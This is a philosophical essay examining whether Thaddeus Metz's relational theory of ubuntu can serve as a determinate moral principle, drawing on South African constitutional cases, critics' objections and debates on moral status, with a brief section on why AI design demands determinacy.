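# Formalizing ubuntu as a determinate moral principle for AI decisions

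## What ubuntu is and what a determinate principle would have to do

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic in which the main task of a human life is to become a real person through right relations with other people. The word comes from the Nguni languages, which include Zulu and Xhosa, and means "humanness". Sotho-Tswana speakers use *botho* for much the same idea, and Shona speakers use *hunhu*. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria who has tried to state ubuntu as a single moral principle, writes in his short introduction *The African Ethic of Ubuntu* (2019) that the ethic is several hundred years old. The written philosophy is much younger. Some of the first black African philosophers to write about ubuntu began in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa*.

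People usually sum up ubuntu with the maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Metz (2011), in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, argues that Nguni speakers mean much more by this than its apparent meaning in English, that nobody survives or does well alone. "Person" here is a term of praise that applies in degrees, so "a person is a person" is a call to become a better one, and "through other persons" describes how to do so. Someone who treats others with hostility or indifference may hear that he "is not a person", or even that he is an animal. This insult criticizes what he has made of himself without denying his moral status, meaning his claim to moral treatment for his own sake. He keeps that status because Metz grounds human dignity in a capacity for community that typical human beings have whether or not they use it well.

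### Ubuntu in public life after apartheid

The word "ubuntu" entered South African law in 1993, when negotiators drafted an interim constitution to replace apartheid. In the closing passage of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993*, they wrote that the country could address its legacy of hatred, fear and guilt on the basis of "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". They also called for understanding rather than vengeance, and reparation rather than retaliation. Himonga, Taylor and Pope (2013) call the clause historic, partly because lawmakers had never before in the country's modern history used a traditional African concept in this way.

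The same passage promised amnesty for political offences, and Parliament kept the promise with the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act 34 of 1995*, repeating the ubuntu clause in the preamble. The Act led to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated gross violations of human rights committed from 1 March 1960 onwards, heard victims, and could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes. Citing its chair, Archbishop Desmond Tutu, Metz holds that ubuntu was largely responsible for the commission's creation. The legal texts show only that lawmakers justified amnesty in the language of ubuntu. The interim constitution was also a negotiated political settlement, which might have included amnesty without the word.

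The arrangement had drawbacks, and people still disagree about whether ubuntu permitted them. In extracts from the commission's report, collected in McMaster University's *MEL References to Restorative Justice and Ubuntu South Africa Report* (2022), the commissioners judged that victims overall had gained far more than they otherwise would have, but conceded that the few with valid civil claims would receive less. Mbebe also objects to the moral framing, arguing that the commission misrepresented ubuntu by turning it into an obligation on victims to forgive. If a police officer killed a woman's son and has since told the truth in public, the constitutional clause does not settle whether ubuntu requires her to forgive him.

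In 1995, judges had to argue from the word "ubuntu" in the first case of South Africa's new Constitutional Court. The case, *The State versus T Makwanyane and M Mchunu*, considered whether the state could still execute murderers. More than 300 people were on death row at the time. Eleven judges heard three days of argument and ruled unanimously against the death penalty, according to the court's account in *The first hearing*.

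Ubuntu played a smaller part in that result than later summaries suggest. Arthur Chaskalson, who wrote the lead judgment, invoked it while discussing retribution, arguing that a society true to ubuntu would wish to prevent crime, not kill criminals to get even. He based his conclusion instead on the rights to life and dignity, the arbitrariness and risk of error in death sentences, the alternative of life imprisonment, and the lack of proof that executions deter crime better. Johann Kriegler reached the same order from the right to life alone. Tholie Madala came closer to making ubuntu a ground of decision. He reasoned that execution runs counter to ubuntu because it gives up on rehabilitating the offender, though he also found that it breached the ban on cruel punishment. Metz's claim that the court appealed to ubuntu in order to judge the death penalty unconstitutional is fair to Madala's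 judgment but rather strong for Chaskalson's.

Pius Langa's opinion in the same case best shows what the word could and could not settle. Langa observed that the constitution left ubuntu undefined, and he gave his own account, in which the community owes each person unconditional respect and each person owes the same respect in return. This raises the question of what follows for someone who fails in that duty. Counsel had suggested that a killer forfeits the right to life. Langa rejected this, mainly because a culture of rights has to protect even the worst people. His word "unconditional" also supports that conclusion, but he chose it himself, and a judge who put more weight on the duty owed in return could have used the same account to support a harsher view.

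The final constitution of 1996 left out ubuntu, but judges kept using it in cases about contracts, civil wrongs and social rights. By 2004 the court was calling it the "underlying motif of the Bill of Rights".

### The three complaints of 2011

Many South African lawyers and intellectuals doubted that ubuntu could serve as a basis for public morality. Metz wrote his 2011 article to answer them, and he groups their objections into three.

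The most common objection is that ubuntu is too vague to justify a particular decision in public. The commentator Eusebius McKaiser wrote that its meaning in a legal setting "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". Even the judge Yvonne Mokgoro, who had praised ubuntu in the death penalty case as a value shared across South Africa's cultures, later wrote that one can grasp it only on a "know it when I see it" basis.

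Critics also complain that ubuntu neglects individual freedom by demanding conformity, majority rule or extreme sacrifice for the group. Metz again finds their best evidence among ubuntu's supporters. Gessler Muxe Nkondo, writing on ubuntu in public policy, placed communal interests and duties "over and above the rights of the individual". Finally, critics doubt that an ethic from small pastoral societies, whose members believed in continuing relationships with their ancestors, suits a large industrial country with many cultures, some of them secular.

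Metz points out that nobody can coherently press all of these objections at once. If ubuntu is so vague that it can be read in any way, it cannot also be collectivist by nature. He replies to the worry about freedom that the communal relationship at the heart of ubuntu is a standard for judging what majorities want, so it cannot consist in obeying them. That relationship is roughly a combination of sharing a way of life and caring for one another's good. On anachronism, he claims only continuity with older beliefs. He notes that South African lawyers still speak of "Roman Dutch law" without reproducing everything the Romans or the Dutch believed, and that precolonial peoples had no single understanding of ubuntu to reproduce.

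The most persistent complaint about ubuntu is that it is vague. Ramalekana, a public lawyer at the University of Cape Town, wants the courts to use ubuntu more, but in *The Uses of Ubuntu under the South African Constitution* (March 2026) she judged much of their use of it "haphazard and under-theorised". She attributes this partly to the difficulty of translating the concept into English and partly to a conservative legal culture. She also blames judges who treat ubuntu as another name for dignity and so never face the tension between its communal emphasis and the constitution's more individualistic values. If she is right, some of the vagueness comes from the courts and not from the ethic itself, but it is still unclear how precise the ethic would become with more theoretical work.

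### What a moral principle may do

Metz does this by constructing a moral theory, which he defines as a principle that identifies, using as few properties as possible, what all right acts have in common and wrong acts lack. He contrasts his theory with two from Western philosophy. Utilitarians hold that an act is right to the extent that it improves people's quality of life, and they usually count everyone's welfare equally and add it up. Harming one person can therefore be right if it brings enough benefit to others. Kantians, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, hold that an act is wrong to the extent that it degrades people's capacity for autonomy, the ability to direct their lives by their own reasoned choices. They think this capacity gives every person an equal dignity, which no amount of benefit to others can justify violating.

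A determinate moral principle may serve as a criterion of what makes acts right, a decision procedure that an agent uses to choose, or an explanation of why verdicts people already accept are correct. Philosophers often hope one principle will serve all three purposes, but a principle that serves one may not serve another. For example, a utilitarian doctor in a crowded emergency ward would probably help fewer people by adding up everyone's future welfare than by following simple triage rules. Her criterion of rightness can therefore give her a reason to use a different decision procedure.

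A principle can also explain a verdict without being able to guide a decision, and for ubuntu this difference matters more. *Ubuntu's Implications for Philosophical Ethics* (Wright 2021) summarizes a talk in which Metz asked whether the very rich may refuse to help people who are poor through no fault of their own. All three theories imply that they may not. The utilitarian points to the harm poverty does, the Kantian to the choices it closes off, and Metz's ubuntu theorist to the fact that the poor have nothing left to give to others. The last explanation is distinctive and may well be the best. But since everyone knew the verdict beforehand, the case cannot show whether the principle would guide someone who didn't know it.

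Metz also wants his principle to provide guidance. He argues that it accounts for much of South Africa's Bill of Rights, and he applies it to disputes about land reform, political power and the use of deadly force by the police, though he does not claim to resolve them conclusively.

### Determinacy

A principle is determinate if it entails a verdict given the facts of a case, even when duties conflict. The verdict can be that an agent may do either of two things, which is different from the principle entailing nothing about the choice. A determinate principle can still be false. For example, "Always rescue the taller person" is an absurd principle, but it entails a verdict in nearly every rescue.

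A list of values is not enough to make a principle determinate. In the death penalty case, Mokgoro named group solidarity, compassion, respect, human dignity and conformity to basic norms among the key values of ubuntu. Suppose a boy steals from a neighbour. Compassion favours leniency, and conformity to norms favours a penalty. Each consideration is pro tanto, meaning that it counts to some extent but others can outweigh it, so the list and the facts together don't determine a verdict.

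To get a verdict, somebody has to add a way to decide between the values. One option is a ranking, such as always putting compassion before conformity, but under a strict ranking the slightest gain in compassion would justify the gravest breach of a norm. Another is a set of weights and an account of how they change with the facts, such as the size of the theft or whether the boy has stolen before. A theorist can also argue that both values are forms of one deeper value and ask which response serves it better. This is the most ambitious route, and anyone building a moral theory in Metz's sense has to take it. It still requires a way to compare cases in terms of the deeper value and a rule about what serving that value means. Madala wrote that ubuntu calls for balancing society's interest against the individual's, which describes the task but leaves the judge to choose the weights.

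Wright reports a simple conflict that Metz's theory does resolve, in which you can save your mother or a young stranger from death, but not both. In this account, a utilitarian saves the stranger, who will probably use fewer resources, and a Kantian picks at random because both have equal dignity. Under ubuntu, you should save your mother because of your long communal tie. The utilitarian verdict depends on a guess about resources, but a determinate principle can give different verdicts when the facts differ. If the choice were between your mother and five strangers, "give priority to existing ties" would no longer be enough, because we would also need to know whether the priority is absolute and, if not, how many strangers outweigh a mother.

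### Why artificial intelligence sharpens the question

Courts can tolerate a fair amount of indeterminacy. The judges of 1995 could wait for a case to arrive, hear three days of argument, and publish reasons for others to criticize. Someone who designs an AI system has to decide in advance how it will act in cases nobody has yet seen, and every copy of the system may then act the same way. The designer can hardly leave the question open, because the system will do something when a conflict arises. It is often sensible to have the system refer hard cases to a person, but the designer must still decide in advance which cases count as hard.

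Developers often train machine learning systems on examples that people have rated. People who know ubuntu when they see it could do the rating, and this could work up to a point without anyone writing a principle down. But raters will disagree in just the cases where duties conflict, and the developer will settle how the system leans by choosing how to combine their ratings. McKaiser's worry about the judge's breakfast then applies to the raters too. Designers need an answer beforehand, but that need is not evidence that ubuntu contains a determinate principle.

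Writers on ubuntu take four broad positions on whether it yields a moral principle. Metz holds that it yields the principle that acts are wrong when they fail to honour people's capacity for communal relationship. Other philosophers agree that it yields a principle but base it on a different value, such as vital force (an energy they believe comes from God and permeates everything), personhood, harmony or the common good. A third group regards ubuntu as a lived practice that theory distorts. A fourth looks to ubuntu for guidance on the institutions and procedures through which people govern AI, more than for verdicts on single acts.

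## Communal relationship as identity and solidarity in Metz's theory

Metz (2022), in *A Relational Moral Theory*, writes that he had long been aware of gaps in Western ethics. He thought that animals matter for their own sake, though less than human beings do, and that many human beings have a dignity, but their pain also matters because it makes their lives worse. He also thought that everyone counts, but a person owes more to those related to her in certain ways. Kantians who base moral status on autonomy struggle to include animals at all, while utilitarians who base it on pleasure and pain struggle to explain why a person matters more than a cat. Metz suspects that both theories go wrong by assuming that the basic moral facts are about individuals taken one at a time. He instead bases morality on how individuals relate to each other, or could. He acknowledges that Confucians and feminist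 ethicists of care had already made relationships central, but they had not tried to state a single principle of right action.

### From relationships to the capacity for them

Metz has revised the principle since *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), the article that started the project. There he held that an action is right insofar as it "respects harmonious relationships", meaning relationships in which people identify with one another and exhibit solidarity. He treated the relationship itself as the end. This version and every later one require people to honour the value by respecting it in each act, not to produce as much of it as possible.

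By 2011 Metz wanted the theory to ground human rights, which everyone has equally, and actual relationships are a poor basis for these. He gives the example of a non-violent person in solitary confinement, who has no communal relationships. If her dignity consisted in having them, she would have no dignity for her jailers to degrade, yet we think they are degrading it. Metz therefore based dignity on the capacity for community, and held that everyone who has this capacity above a certain threshold has equal dignity, even if some of them are better at friendship than others.

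The principle of right action in the same article still included both candidates. It states that acts are wrong to the extent that they "fail to respect friendship or the capacity for it". An act can fail to respect one but not the other. A stranger who insults a friendless man damages no friendship, but he does slight the man's capacity for it. Someone who lets an old friendship lapse ends something valuable without obviously slighting anyone's capacity to form other friendships.

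In his 2022 book, Metz chose the capacity for communal relationship as the basis of right action. An act is now right just when it treats individuals with respect "in virtue of their capacity to be a party to harmonious ways of relating". Our fundamental duties are therefore towards the individuals who have this capacity. Woodard, in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, quotes Metz's explanation: "It is not a communal relationship itself towards which we fundamentally have duties".

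A principle about individuals and their capacities is less exposed to two earlier criticisms. Oyowe (2013) objected that individual rights cannot rest on a theory whose most fundamental value, communal harmony, lies outside the individual. Molefe, in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, argued that a woman who favours her friend strictly because of their friendship fails to value the friend for her own sake. Molefe's objection still partly applies, because Metz continues to give existing ties extra moral weight.

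### The eight parts of a communal relationship

Metz's analysis of the relationship itself has been more stable. It combines identity and solidarity, and in the 2022 book each has four parts. To identify with others is to be disposed to think of oneself as part of a "we", to enjoy a sense of belonging with them, to coordinate one's activity with theirs, and to do so for their sake or for the sake of the relationship. To exhibit solidarity with someone is to pay attention to them to understand them and their goals, to sympathize with them, to act to improve their condition, and to do so out of compassion or altruism.

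Suppose all eight parts are present when Lindiwe spends a Saturday helping her brother mend his roof. She thinks of the house as something "we" look after, and she likes being up there with him. She fits her work to his, stopping when he wants to stop, because she cares about him and about how the two of them get on. She has found out that he wants a dry room for his daughter, not the new roof she would have chosen. She feels for him in his worry, her work makes the room drier, and she isn't doing it to be owed a favour.

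Any one of these elements can easily be missing. If Lindiwe mends the part of the roof that bothers her most without asking about the daughter's room, she fails to attend to her brother's goals. If she sends a contractor as a surprise, she may understand, sympathize and help for his sake, but she hasn't coordinated with him. If she comes only because their mother insisted, and spends the day wishing she were elsewhere, the roof may be just as good, but much of the relationship is missing. By "condition" Metz means more than comfort, including becoming a better person, so Lindiwe could show solidarity by telling her brother that he drinks too much, even if this spoils his afternoon.

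In 2011 Metz gave two examples to show that identity and solidarity can occur separately. Someone who helps a stranger anonymously shows solidarity without identity. Workers and managers in a capitalist firm probably identify with one another, but they lack solidarity because typical workers neither sympathize with managers nor work for their sake. The firm example fits less well with Metz's later definition. If people have to coordinate for the sake of others or of the relationship, workers who cooperate only for their wages fall short on identity too. Identity and solidarity now overlap in the motives they require, so fewer relationships will count as having one without the other.

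Metz argues for combining identity and solidarity because the combination is familiar and attractive. It is roughly what English speakers mean by friendship, in a broad sense, or even love. He also finds both elements in practices that African philosophers have long praised, such as extended families, collective harvesting and the search for consensus.

Combining identity and solidarity also helps explain why some familiar wrongs are wrong. People can fail to identify with others by being alienated from them or, going further, by trying to undermine their ends. They can fail at solidarity through indifference or cruelty. Someone who deceives, coerces or exploits another person typically sets himself apart from her, subordinates her instead of coordinating with her, acts for his own good or a third party's, and doesn't care how she fares. A utilitarian would object to the harm and a Kantian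 to the damaged autonomy. Metz's account also covers what victims often resent most, being treated as an enemy or a tool.

This analysis is much more precise than "a person is a person through other persons", but it does not rank its parts. If the contractor would do a far better job than Lindiwe, sending him does more for her brother's condition, while climbing up herself does more for their sense of being together. Metz holds that identity and solidarity ought to occur together, but she cannot tell from this what to do when she can have more of one only by giving up some of the other.

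### The sixteen intuitions

Metz tests his principle by asking whether it explains sixteen intuitions about wrong acts. Woodard reports that an intuition here is a judgement about an act that most informed people hold firmly and that is less controversial than the principles being tested. Substantial evidence could still overturn it.

Some of the sixteen are global, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money without their consent, or to have sex with someone against her will for pleasure or a sense of power. Others are more salient in Africa, such as that it is wrong to resolve a political conflict while people still dissent when one could seek consensus, or for political leaders to neglect what would probably make people's lives go better. According to the full list, it is also wrong to permit large inequalities of wealth, create wealth from selfish motives, fail to greet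 people, not take part in customs, or remain single and childless.

Metz claims that the relational theory explains all sixteen. It explains the judgement about selfish business well, since a trader who cares only about his own profit lacks the sense of togetherness and the concern for others' good that communal relationships involve. The greeting example also supports the theory. A young man who walks past an elder in silence may do her no measurable harm, but he withholds attention and a small sign that they belong together. The judgement about staying single is harder to use as evidence. Presumably the explanation is that a person without a family leaves much of his capacity to commune unused, and readers who see nothing wrong in that will count the implication against the theory.

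The choice of intuitions therefore matters a great deal, and critics questioned it from the start. Farland (2007), in *‘African Intuitions’ and Moral Theory*, agreed that intuitions are fundamental to moral thinking but doubted that Metz had started from the right sort. Metz does filter them. Replying to critics in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) notes that some African philosophers have apparently approved of giving men and women different education and work, but he thinks a moral theory should leave this out, even one that interprets the African tradition. This seems right, but it means that the remaining judgements are those acceptable to a global audience of philosophers, so it is less surprising that a theory built for this audience fits them.

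Metz also requires the explanations to be secular. Many African peoples regard ancestors as wise members of the clan who live on after the death of their bodies, but people can accept Metz's principle without believing in them. If ancestors do exist, the principle would guide people in dealing with them. More broadly, Metz wants to avoid deriving moral conclusions from disputed claims about what exists. *How not to ground an African moral theory* (Flikschuh, 2025) replies that he does moral metaphysics himself when he derives people's moral status from properties that are supposed to confer value. The objection suggests that a claim such as "the capacity to commune confers dignity" needs as much defence as the spiritual claims it replaces, though it doesn't threaten the theory's secular content.

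The sixteen intuitions are also limited because they all concern pro tanto wrongs, meaning acts that are wrong other things being equal. A theory could explain every one and still imply nothing about cases in which two of them conflict. Metz plainly wants a theory to do more than this. In the 2025 reply he criticizes the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would wish them to treat us, for being indeterminate whenever someone has to bear a burden or there isn't enough of a good for everyone. He adds that appeals to human dignity lead to different verdicts on euthanasia depending on whether dignity lies in being alive, in autonomy, or in the capacity to love and be loved. These criticisms are fair, and they apply to any principle whose supporters test it only on pro tanto wrongs.

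In *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp want better evidence about which intuitions people have. They point out that psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, when Margaret Clark and Judson Mills began to distinguish communal from exchange relationships. In a communal relationship, people give benefits in response to need and may not keep count. In an exchange relationship, they expect a comparable benefit in return and keep track of who has contributed what. Clark and Mills (1979) found that people who wanted an exchange relationship with someone liked that person more for returning a benefit, while people who wanted a communal relationship liked the person less for it.

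Some of this research supports Metz by suggesting that Westerners also think care should increase with social closeness, so the theory's appeal need not be local. But the theory has difficulty with exchange relationships. Most people would not want their plumber to offer them romantic advice or surprise them with expensive gifts, and Calcott and Earp conclude that Metz says too little about dealings in which friendliness is out of place. He could answer that solidarity begins with attending to what the other person wants, and that the customer wants a working tap. This would explain why the plumber shouldn't offer the advice or the gifts, but not why two business partners should keep accounts and two close friends perhaps should not. However, an experiment that measures liking is only indirect evidence about what people judge to be wrong.

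Calcott and Earp also observe that Metz treats each person's capacity for friendliness as fixed, and they ask why people should not increase it, for example by taking MDMA or psychedelics in a safe and supervised setting. Metz replies in 2025 that he would not want a spouse who was with him because of drugs. He wants her to choose him even though she has other options, and he wants the choice to come from her. If he is right, a communal relationship has to be voluntary as well as warm. The eight parts don't state this separately, although elsewhere he has included voluntary participation in his account of identity.

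### Which beings matter, and how much

A being has the capacity to commune as a subject if it can by its nature identify with others and exhibit solidarity with them. It has the capacity to commune as an object if human beings could do these things with it, which requires that it have goals or some kind of good. Most adult human beings have both capacities. A dog probably cannot think of itself as part of a "we", but its owner can include it in one, help it get what it wants, and act for its sake out of sympathy, none of which anyone can do with a shrub.

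The words "by its nature" refer to what Metz calls a being's "biological constitution," so a drunk man who is unable to sympathize with anybody tonight still has the capacity to do so. This raises the question of whether a machine could have such a capacity. The being also doesn't have to be in any actual relationship. A pig that no human being has ever cared for still counts, since somebody could care for it.

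Metz (2011) proposed in *An African Theory of Moral Status* that a being's moral status rises with its capacity to take part in communal relationships with us. Beings that can be both subjects and objects of such relationships have full moral status, or dignity. Those that can only be objects have partial status, which comes in degrees, so a chimpanzee matters more than a cat and a cat more than a worm. Rocks and shrubs have no moral status, although people may have strong reasons to protect them for the sake of other beings. Metz adapts this ranking from a traditional African view in which rocks, plants, animals and people have increasing amounts of life-force, but he replaces life-force with the capacity to commune. Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, argues that Metz is mistaken to think the theory limits moral status to sentient beings.

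Metz applies the ranking to practical cases in his chapter for Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023). The urgent interests of a being with full status come before those of a being with partial status, while the urgent interests of a being with partial status come before anyone's trivial interests. People may therefore factory-farm chickens if they have no other source of protein, but not because they like the taste. These rules settle the extreme cases, but by themselves they don't determine how much a farmer's moderate interest, such as a noticeably better income, counts against a chicken's life. On whether to kill a predator that threatens other animals but helps keep an ecosystem stable, Metz says that people must calculate and balance, and that he has "no algorithm" to offer.

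In Metz's theory, newborn babies have only partial moral status because they cannot yet identify with anybody. Some people with severe mental incapacities also have only partial status. Calcott and Earp expect that many readers will see newborns' partial status as a reason to reject the theory, and that advocates for disabled people will object as well. Metz replied to a version of this worry in 2011. He argued that every account of dignity will leave out some human beings unless it bases dignity simply on human DNA, and that those left out can still have moral status on another basis.

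He also ranks these human beings above animals with similar mental abilities, because he thinks we are more able to commune with them. The environmental ethicist Darrel Moellendorf objected that Metz's support for this is how much people do commune with other human beings, not how much they could. Metz replied in 2025 that what people often and readily do is some evidence of what they can do. It is some evidence, but people may also neglect animals out of habit or prejudice, and many owners are closer to their dog than to any stranger with dementia.

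Samuel and Fayemi devoted an article to this approach, *A Critique of Thaddeus Metz’s Modal Relational Account of Moral Status* (2020), after drawing on it in their own work the year before. The account is "modal" because it counts possible relationships as well as actual ones. Metz replies to them and several other critics in his chapter for Tosam and Masitera. The objections he lists include that the theory allows people to dominate the mentally incapacitated, and that it wrongly excludes intelligent aliens, the dead, and species as distinct from their members.

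Molefe imagined Martians who are capable of friendship among themselves but cannot interact with human beings in any way. Metz accepts that they would have no moral status in relation to us, and asks what we could owe beings we could neither help nor harm. He allows that they might still have great value, even a dignity. He says that his theory concerns only the duties of human agents, and that Martians might have duties to each other.

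This is convincing for beings we cannot affect. It doesn't help with beings we can affect but could never befriend, which are closer to Calcott and Earp's example of the octopus. Suppose a species of clever sea creatures cared deeply for one another but took no interest in us. They would have full status if the ability to commune with anyone is enough, but not if it must be the ability to commune with human beings. Metz's wording supports both readings, since he usually speaks of communal relationships "with us" but defines a subject as a being that can identify with "others".

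### Woodard's questions about the foundation

Woodard asks why the capacity to act should raise a being's status at all. Agents matter in special ways because they can help and harm others and because others can interfere with their choices. To set these reasons aside, he imagines two individuals, Agent and Patient, who can gain or suffer to the same extent. Agent has the capacity to act by nature, but contingent circumstances prevent her from ever using it. Patient has no such capacity. If we can give the same benefit to only one of them, Metz's theory implies that we should give it to Agent. Woodard cannot see why Agent's interests should matter more.

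Metz supports ranking subjects above mere objects mainly with the judgement that a driver who must hit either a person or a cat should hit the cat. But a person and a cat differ in many ways besides agency, so Woodard's case is a cleaner test. His case is very artificial, and he reports only his own reaction, whereas Metz would want a widely shared judgement. But real cases can come fairly close to it. For example, two children may never be able to act, one because of an injury at birth and the other because of a genetic condition. If the injury is contingent and the condition belongs to the second child's nature, the theory gives the first child higher status, a ranking few people would want a hospital to act on.

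Woodard is also puzzled that the capacity to commune should matter more than the relationships. We usually value a capacity for what it lets us do, so it would be natural to value this one because communing is valuable. Metz appears to deny this. Woodard understands that Metz wants a theory that rules out certain ways of treating people whatever the results, but he doubts that the claim is plausible apart from this use. The case of solitary confinement doesn't settle the question, because someone could accept that a prisoner keeps her dignity without any actual relationships and still think that her capacity matters because of the relationships it makes possible.

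Metz elsewhere draws a distinction that partly resolves the puzzle. Something can be good for its own sake, as a beautiful piece of music may be, without anyone owing it anything. He could say the same about friendships. They are good in themselves, but a man who betrays his friend wrongs the friend rather than the friendship. This explains why duties are owed to individuals, but not why their capacity has the highest value. A defender may have to allow that some of this value comes from the relationships after all.

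Woodard's last question is about what follows from valuing the capacity. Metz derives positive duties from it: we should commune with others and help them commune with third parties. But people can use the same capacity to build a toxic relationship that makes everyone in it miserable, and presumably we have no duty to help with that. Metz compares his view to Kant's, on which respecting a coin collector includes helping her collect coins. Woodard points out that coin collecting is harmless, and that Kant has a separate test, the categorical imperative, for excluding harmful ends. He asks what excludes toxic relationships in Metz's theory, if the explanation cannot be that some relationships are better than others.

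The definition of solidarity may provide part of the answer, because people who only make each other miserable are probably not attending to one another's good. A loyal and affectionate gang of thieves is a harder case, since its members may show each other all eight parts of a communal relationship. Metz can reply that the thieves treat their victims with contempt, even though the victims have the same capacity to commune. Respect for everyone's capacity would then limit which relationships anyone has reason to support, much as respect for rational agency limits which ends a Kantian may help others pursue. How well this reply works depends on what respecting that capacity requires when helping some people to commune means being unfriendly to others.

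## Honouring communal relationships instead of maximizing them

Metz's (2011) principle requires people to honour communal relationships in each act rather than promote them, which would mean bringing about as many as possible. He explains why with the well-known example of a surgeon who could save three dying patients by killing one healthy person and transplanting his organs. The three would go home to their families and friends, so in the long run the killing might leave more communal relationships in the world than sparing him would. A surgeon who honours communal relationships will not kill him, regardless of how many friendships his organs would save.

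The contrast owes much to the philosopher Philip Pettit, and Woodard cites his *Consequentialism and Respect for Persons* (1989) for it. Consequentialists think that the right response to anything valuable is to promote it. Deontologists think that some ways of treating individuals are wrong in themselves, at least to some degree, whatever the results. Consequentialists and deontologists can agree entirely about what is valuable. Someone could accept all eight parts of Metz's account of communal relationship and still tell the surgeon to go ahead, so the instruction to honour such relationships decides her case.

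People who honour a value can still care about results. On Metz's rough definition, honouring communal relationships means being as friendly as you can yourself, and doing what you can to foster friendliness in others without using "a very unfriendly means". A woman who wants to reconcile her two estranged brothers might falsely tell each of them that the other has been asking after him. Metz counts deception as unfriendly, but it is hard to call her lie very unfriendly, so the definition seems to allow it. We would need a further judgement to say how serious a lie has to be before the definition rules it out.

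### The duties that follow

Metz derives both negative and positive duties from honouring people's capacity to commune. Metz (2014) states the negative duties in a way that helps with hard cases: we should not stunt someone's capacity for the sake of something worth less, and we should not treat innocent people in an anti-social way. He needs both duties in the surgeon case, because three patients' capacities are presumably not worth less than one donor's. The first duty alone might therefore allow the surgeon to operate, but the second forbids it.

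He explains many human rights in the same way. Slavery, apartheid and genocide all involve enormous hostility toward people who have done nothing comparable. The positive duties explain why a state should provide food, education, housing and health care, because people need these to commune with anyone. They also explain a right to culture, because a culture is one way people have already used their capacity to commune.

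In a 2025 reply to critics, Metz applied the negative duties to business. Edwin Etieyibo had suggested that a theory giving extra weight to existing ties would let a firm sell cigarettes to distant strangers, so long as the firm and its community kept the proceeds. Metz answered that it is very unfriendly to exploit people's addiction to sell them something that may kill them, and that it is normally wrong to treat innocent people this way even to create more friendliness elsewhere. In his view, a firm may favour those close to it when it hands out benefits, but not by sacrificing the urgent interests of innocent outsiders.

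The positive duties raise the opposite worry, that they are too demanding. Qingjuan Sun, who compares Metz's theory with Confucian ethics, objects that a duty to come closer to others tends to deprive people of the right to be alone. Metz accepts that this is somewhat of a problem for his theory. He replies that even if a hermit ought to seek company, others may have no right to force him to. This fits well with honouring communal relationships, since forcing him would be unfriendly. Metz also suggests that people have duties to themselves, which could justify some solitude. But the hermit would then have to balance these against his duties to others, and Metz does not say how.

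### Meeting unfriendliness with unfriendliness

Metz noticed in 2011 that a ban on ever treating anyone in a very unfriendly way would require people to be pacifists. He pointed out that almost nobody who believes in human rights is a pacifist, and that one of the least controversial rights is a claim on the state to use force, if necessary, against attackers. His solution is to consider how the person being treated this way has behaved. Treating someone in a substantially unfriendly way degrades her capacity for friendliness unless it counteracts a proportionate unfriendliness of her own. If harsh treatment is necessary to prevent or correct her unfriendliness, it need not degrade her, because respecting her capacity means responding to how she has used it.

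In his 2022 book, Metz imagines a peacekeeper who comes across attackers trying to kill a woman merely because of her ethnicity. The peacekeeper may shoot them if this is necessary to protect her, and she may fight back too. Killing the attackers is wrong if a warning shot would scare them off. The peacekeeper and the woman act permissibly whether or not they feel anger, though Metz thinks anger might reflect well on their characters.

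Someone who promoted communal relationships would usually also tell the peacekeeper to shoot, but for a reason that could easily fail. Suppose there are eight attackers, all with large and loving families, and the woman lives alone and sees nobody. Killing them might then destroy more relationships than it saves. This should make no difference to Metz, presumably because he compares what each attacker is doing, which is attempting murder, with what the peacekeeper does to that attacker.

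Bernard Matolino doubts that a relational ethic can allow any of this. As Metz reports the objection, such an ethic could never prescribe anti-social behaviour, only peaceful responses such as heading off conflict, rehabilitating offenders and encouraging forgiveness. Some relational ethicists accept that conclusion, including, according to Metz, Mechthild Nagel. Metz rejects it because his theory fundamentally requires respect for people's capacity to relate communally, and does not require them to relate communally on every occasion. That respect can permit unfriendly acts that prevent, correct or punish an initial and greater unfriendliness.

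Matolino's objection would be strong against a theory that made the relationship itself fundamental, since shooting a man is not a way of communing with him. Metz avoids the objection by making the capacity for such relationships fundamental, but he then has to say that the peacekeeper respects a man's capacity to love while permanently destroying it. That claim sounds odd, though it is most plausible in cases like this one, where the only alternative is to let the attacker destroy the same capacity in someone who has not misused hers.

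In *Human Dignity, Capital Punishment, and an African Moral Theory* (2010), Metz had already argued that the Constitutional Court's ubuntu-based explanations of why execution is degrading also count, implausibly, against deadly force towards aggressors. For example, Madala objected that execution gives up on rehabilitating the offender, but the peacekeeper who kills the attackers gives up on that too. Metz's 2011 rule separates the cases by whether deadly force is necessary. The attackers will kill the woman unless someone stops them, whereas a murderer in a secure prison threatens hardly anybody.

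The same rule limits punishment. In 2011, Metz held that it would be unjust to harm an offender merely because he deserves it, and that intentional harm has to protect possible victims or compensate actual ones. He thought this explained why people associate ubuntu with both self-defence and restorative justice. In 2025 he distinguishes "punishing" from preventing and correcting. His view hasn't changed if he only means punishment that protects or compensates somebody, but if he means punishing people merely because they deserve it, he has given up a limit that made the earlier rule attractive.

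The rule has more trouble with people who are dangerous through no fault of their own. Metz compares a kidnapper, who locks an innocent person in a room for ransom, with officials who lock someone in a room to protect others from a deadly disease. He first says that the two cases differ in their purpose. Later in the article he adds that the carrier may be confined if she voluntarily refuses to isolate herself, which makes her partly responsible. But a carrier who is delirious or three years old has not been unfriendly to anybody, so the rule does not permit locking her up, even though most people would think it right to do so. If the protective purpose is enough to justify confining her, innocence protects people less than Metz suggests elsewhere, and we need to know how much less.

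### Whether harmony can support individual rights

Oyowe (2013) denies that communal harmony can ground individual rights. He starts from a formula in Metz's 2007 article, under which an act is right insofar as it "produces harmony and reduces discord". He thinks the later ban on sacrificing individuals introduces individual freedom as another basic value. He then asks what happens when harmony and freedom conflict, as in the case of a gay man whose community abhors homosexuality and regards it as a threat to its harmony.

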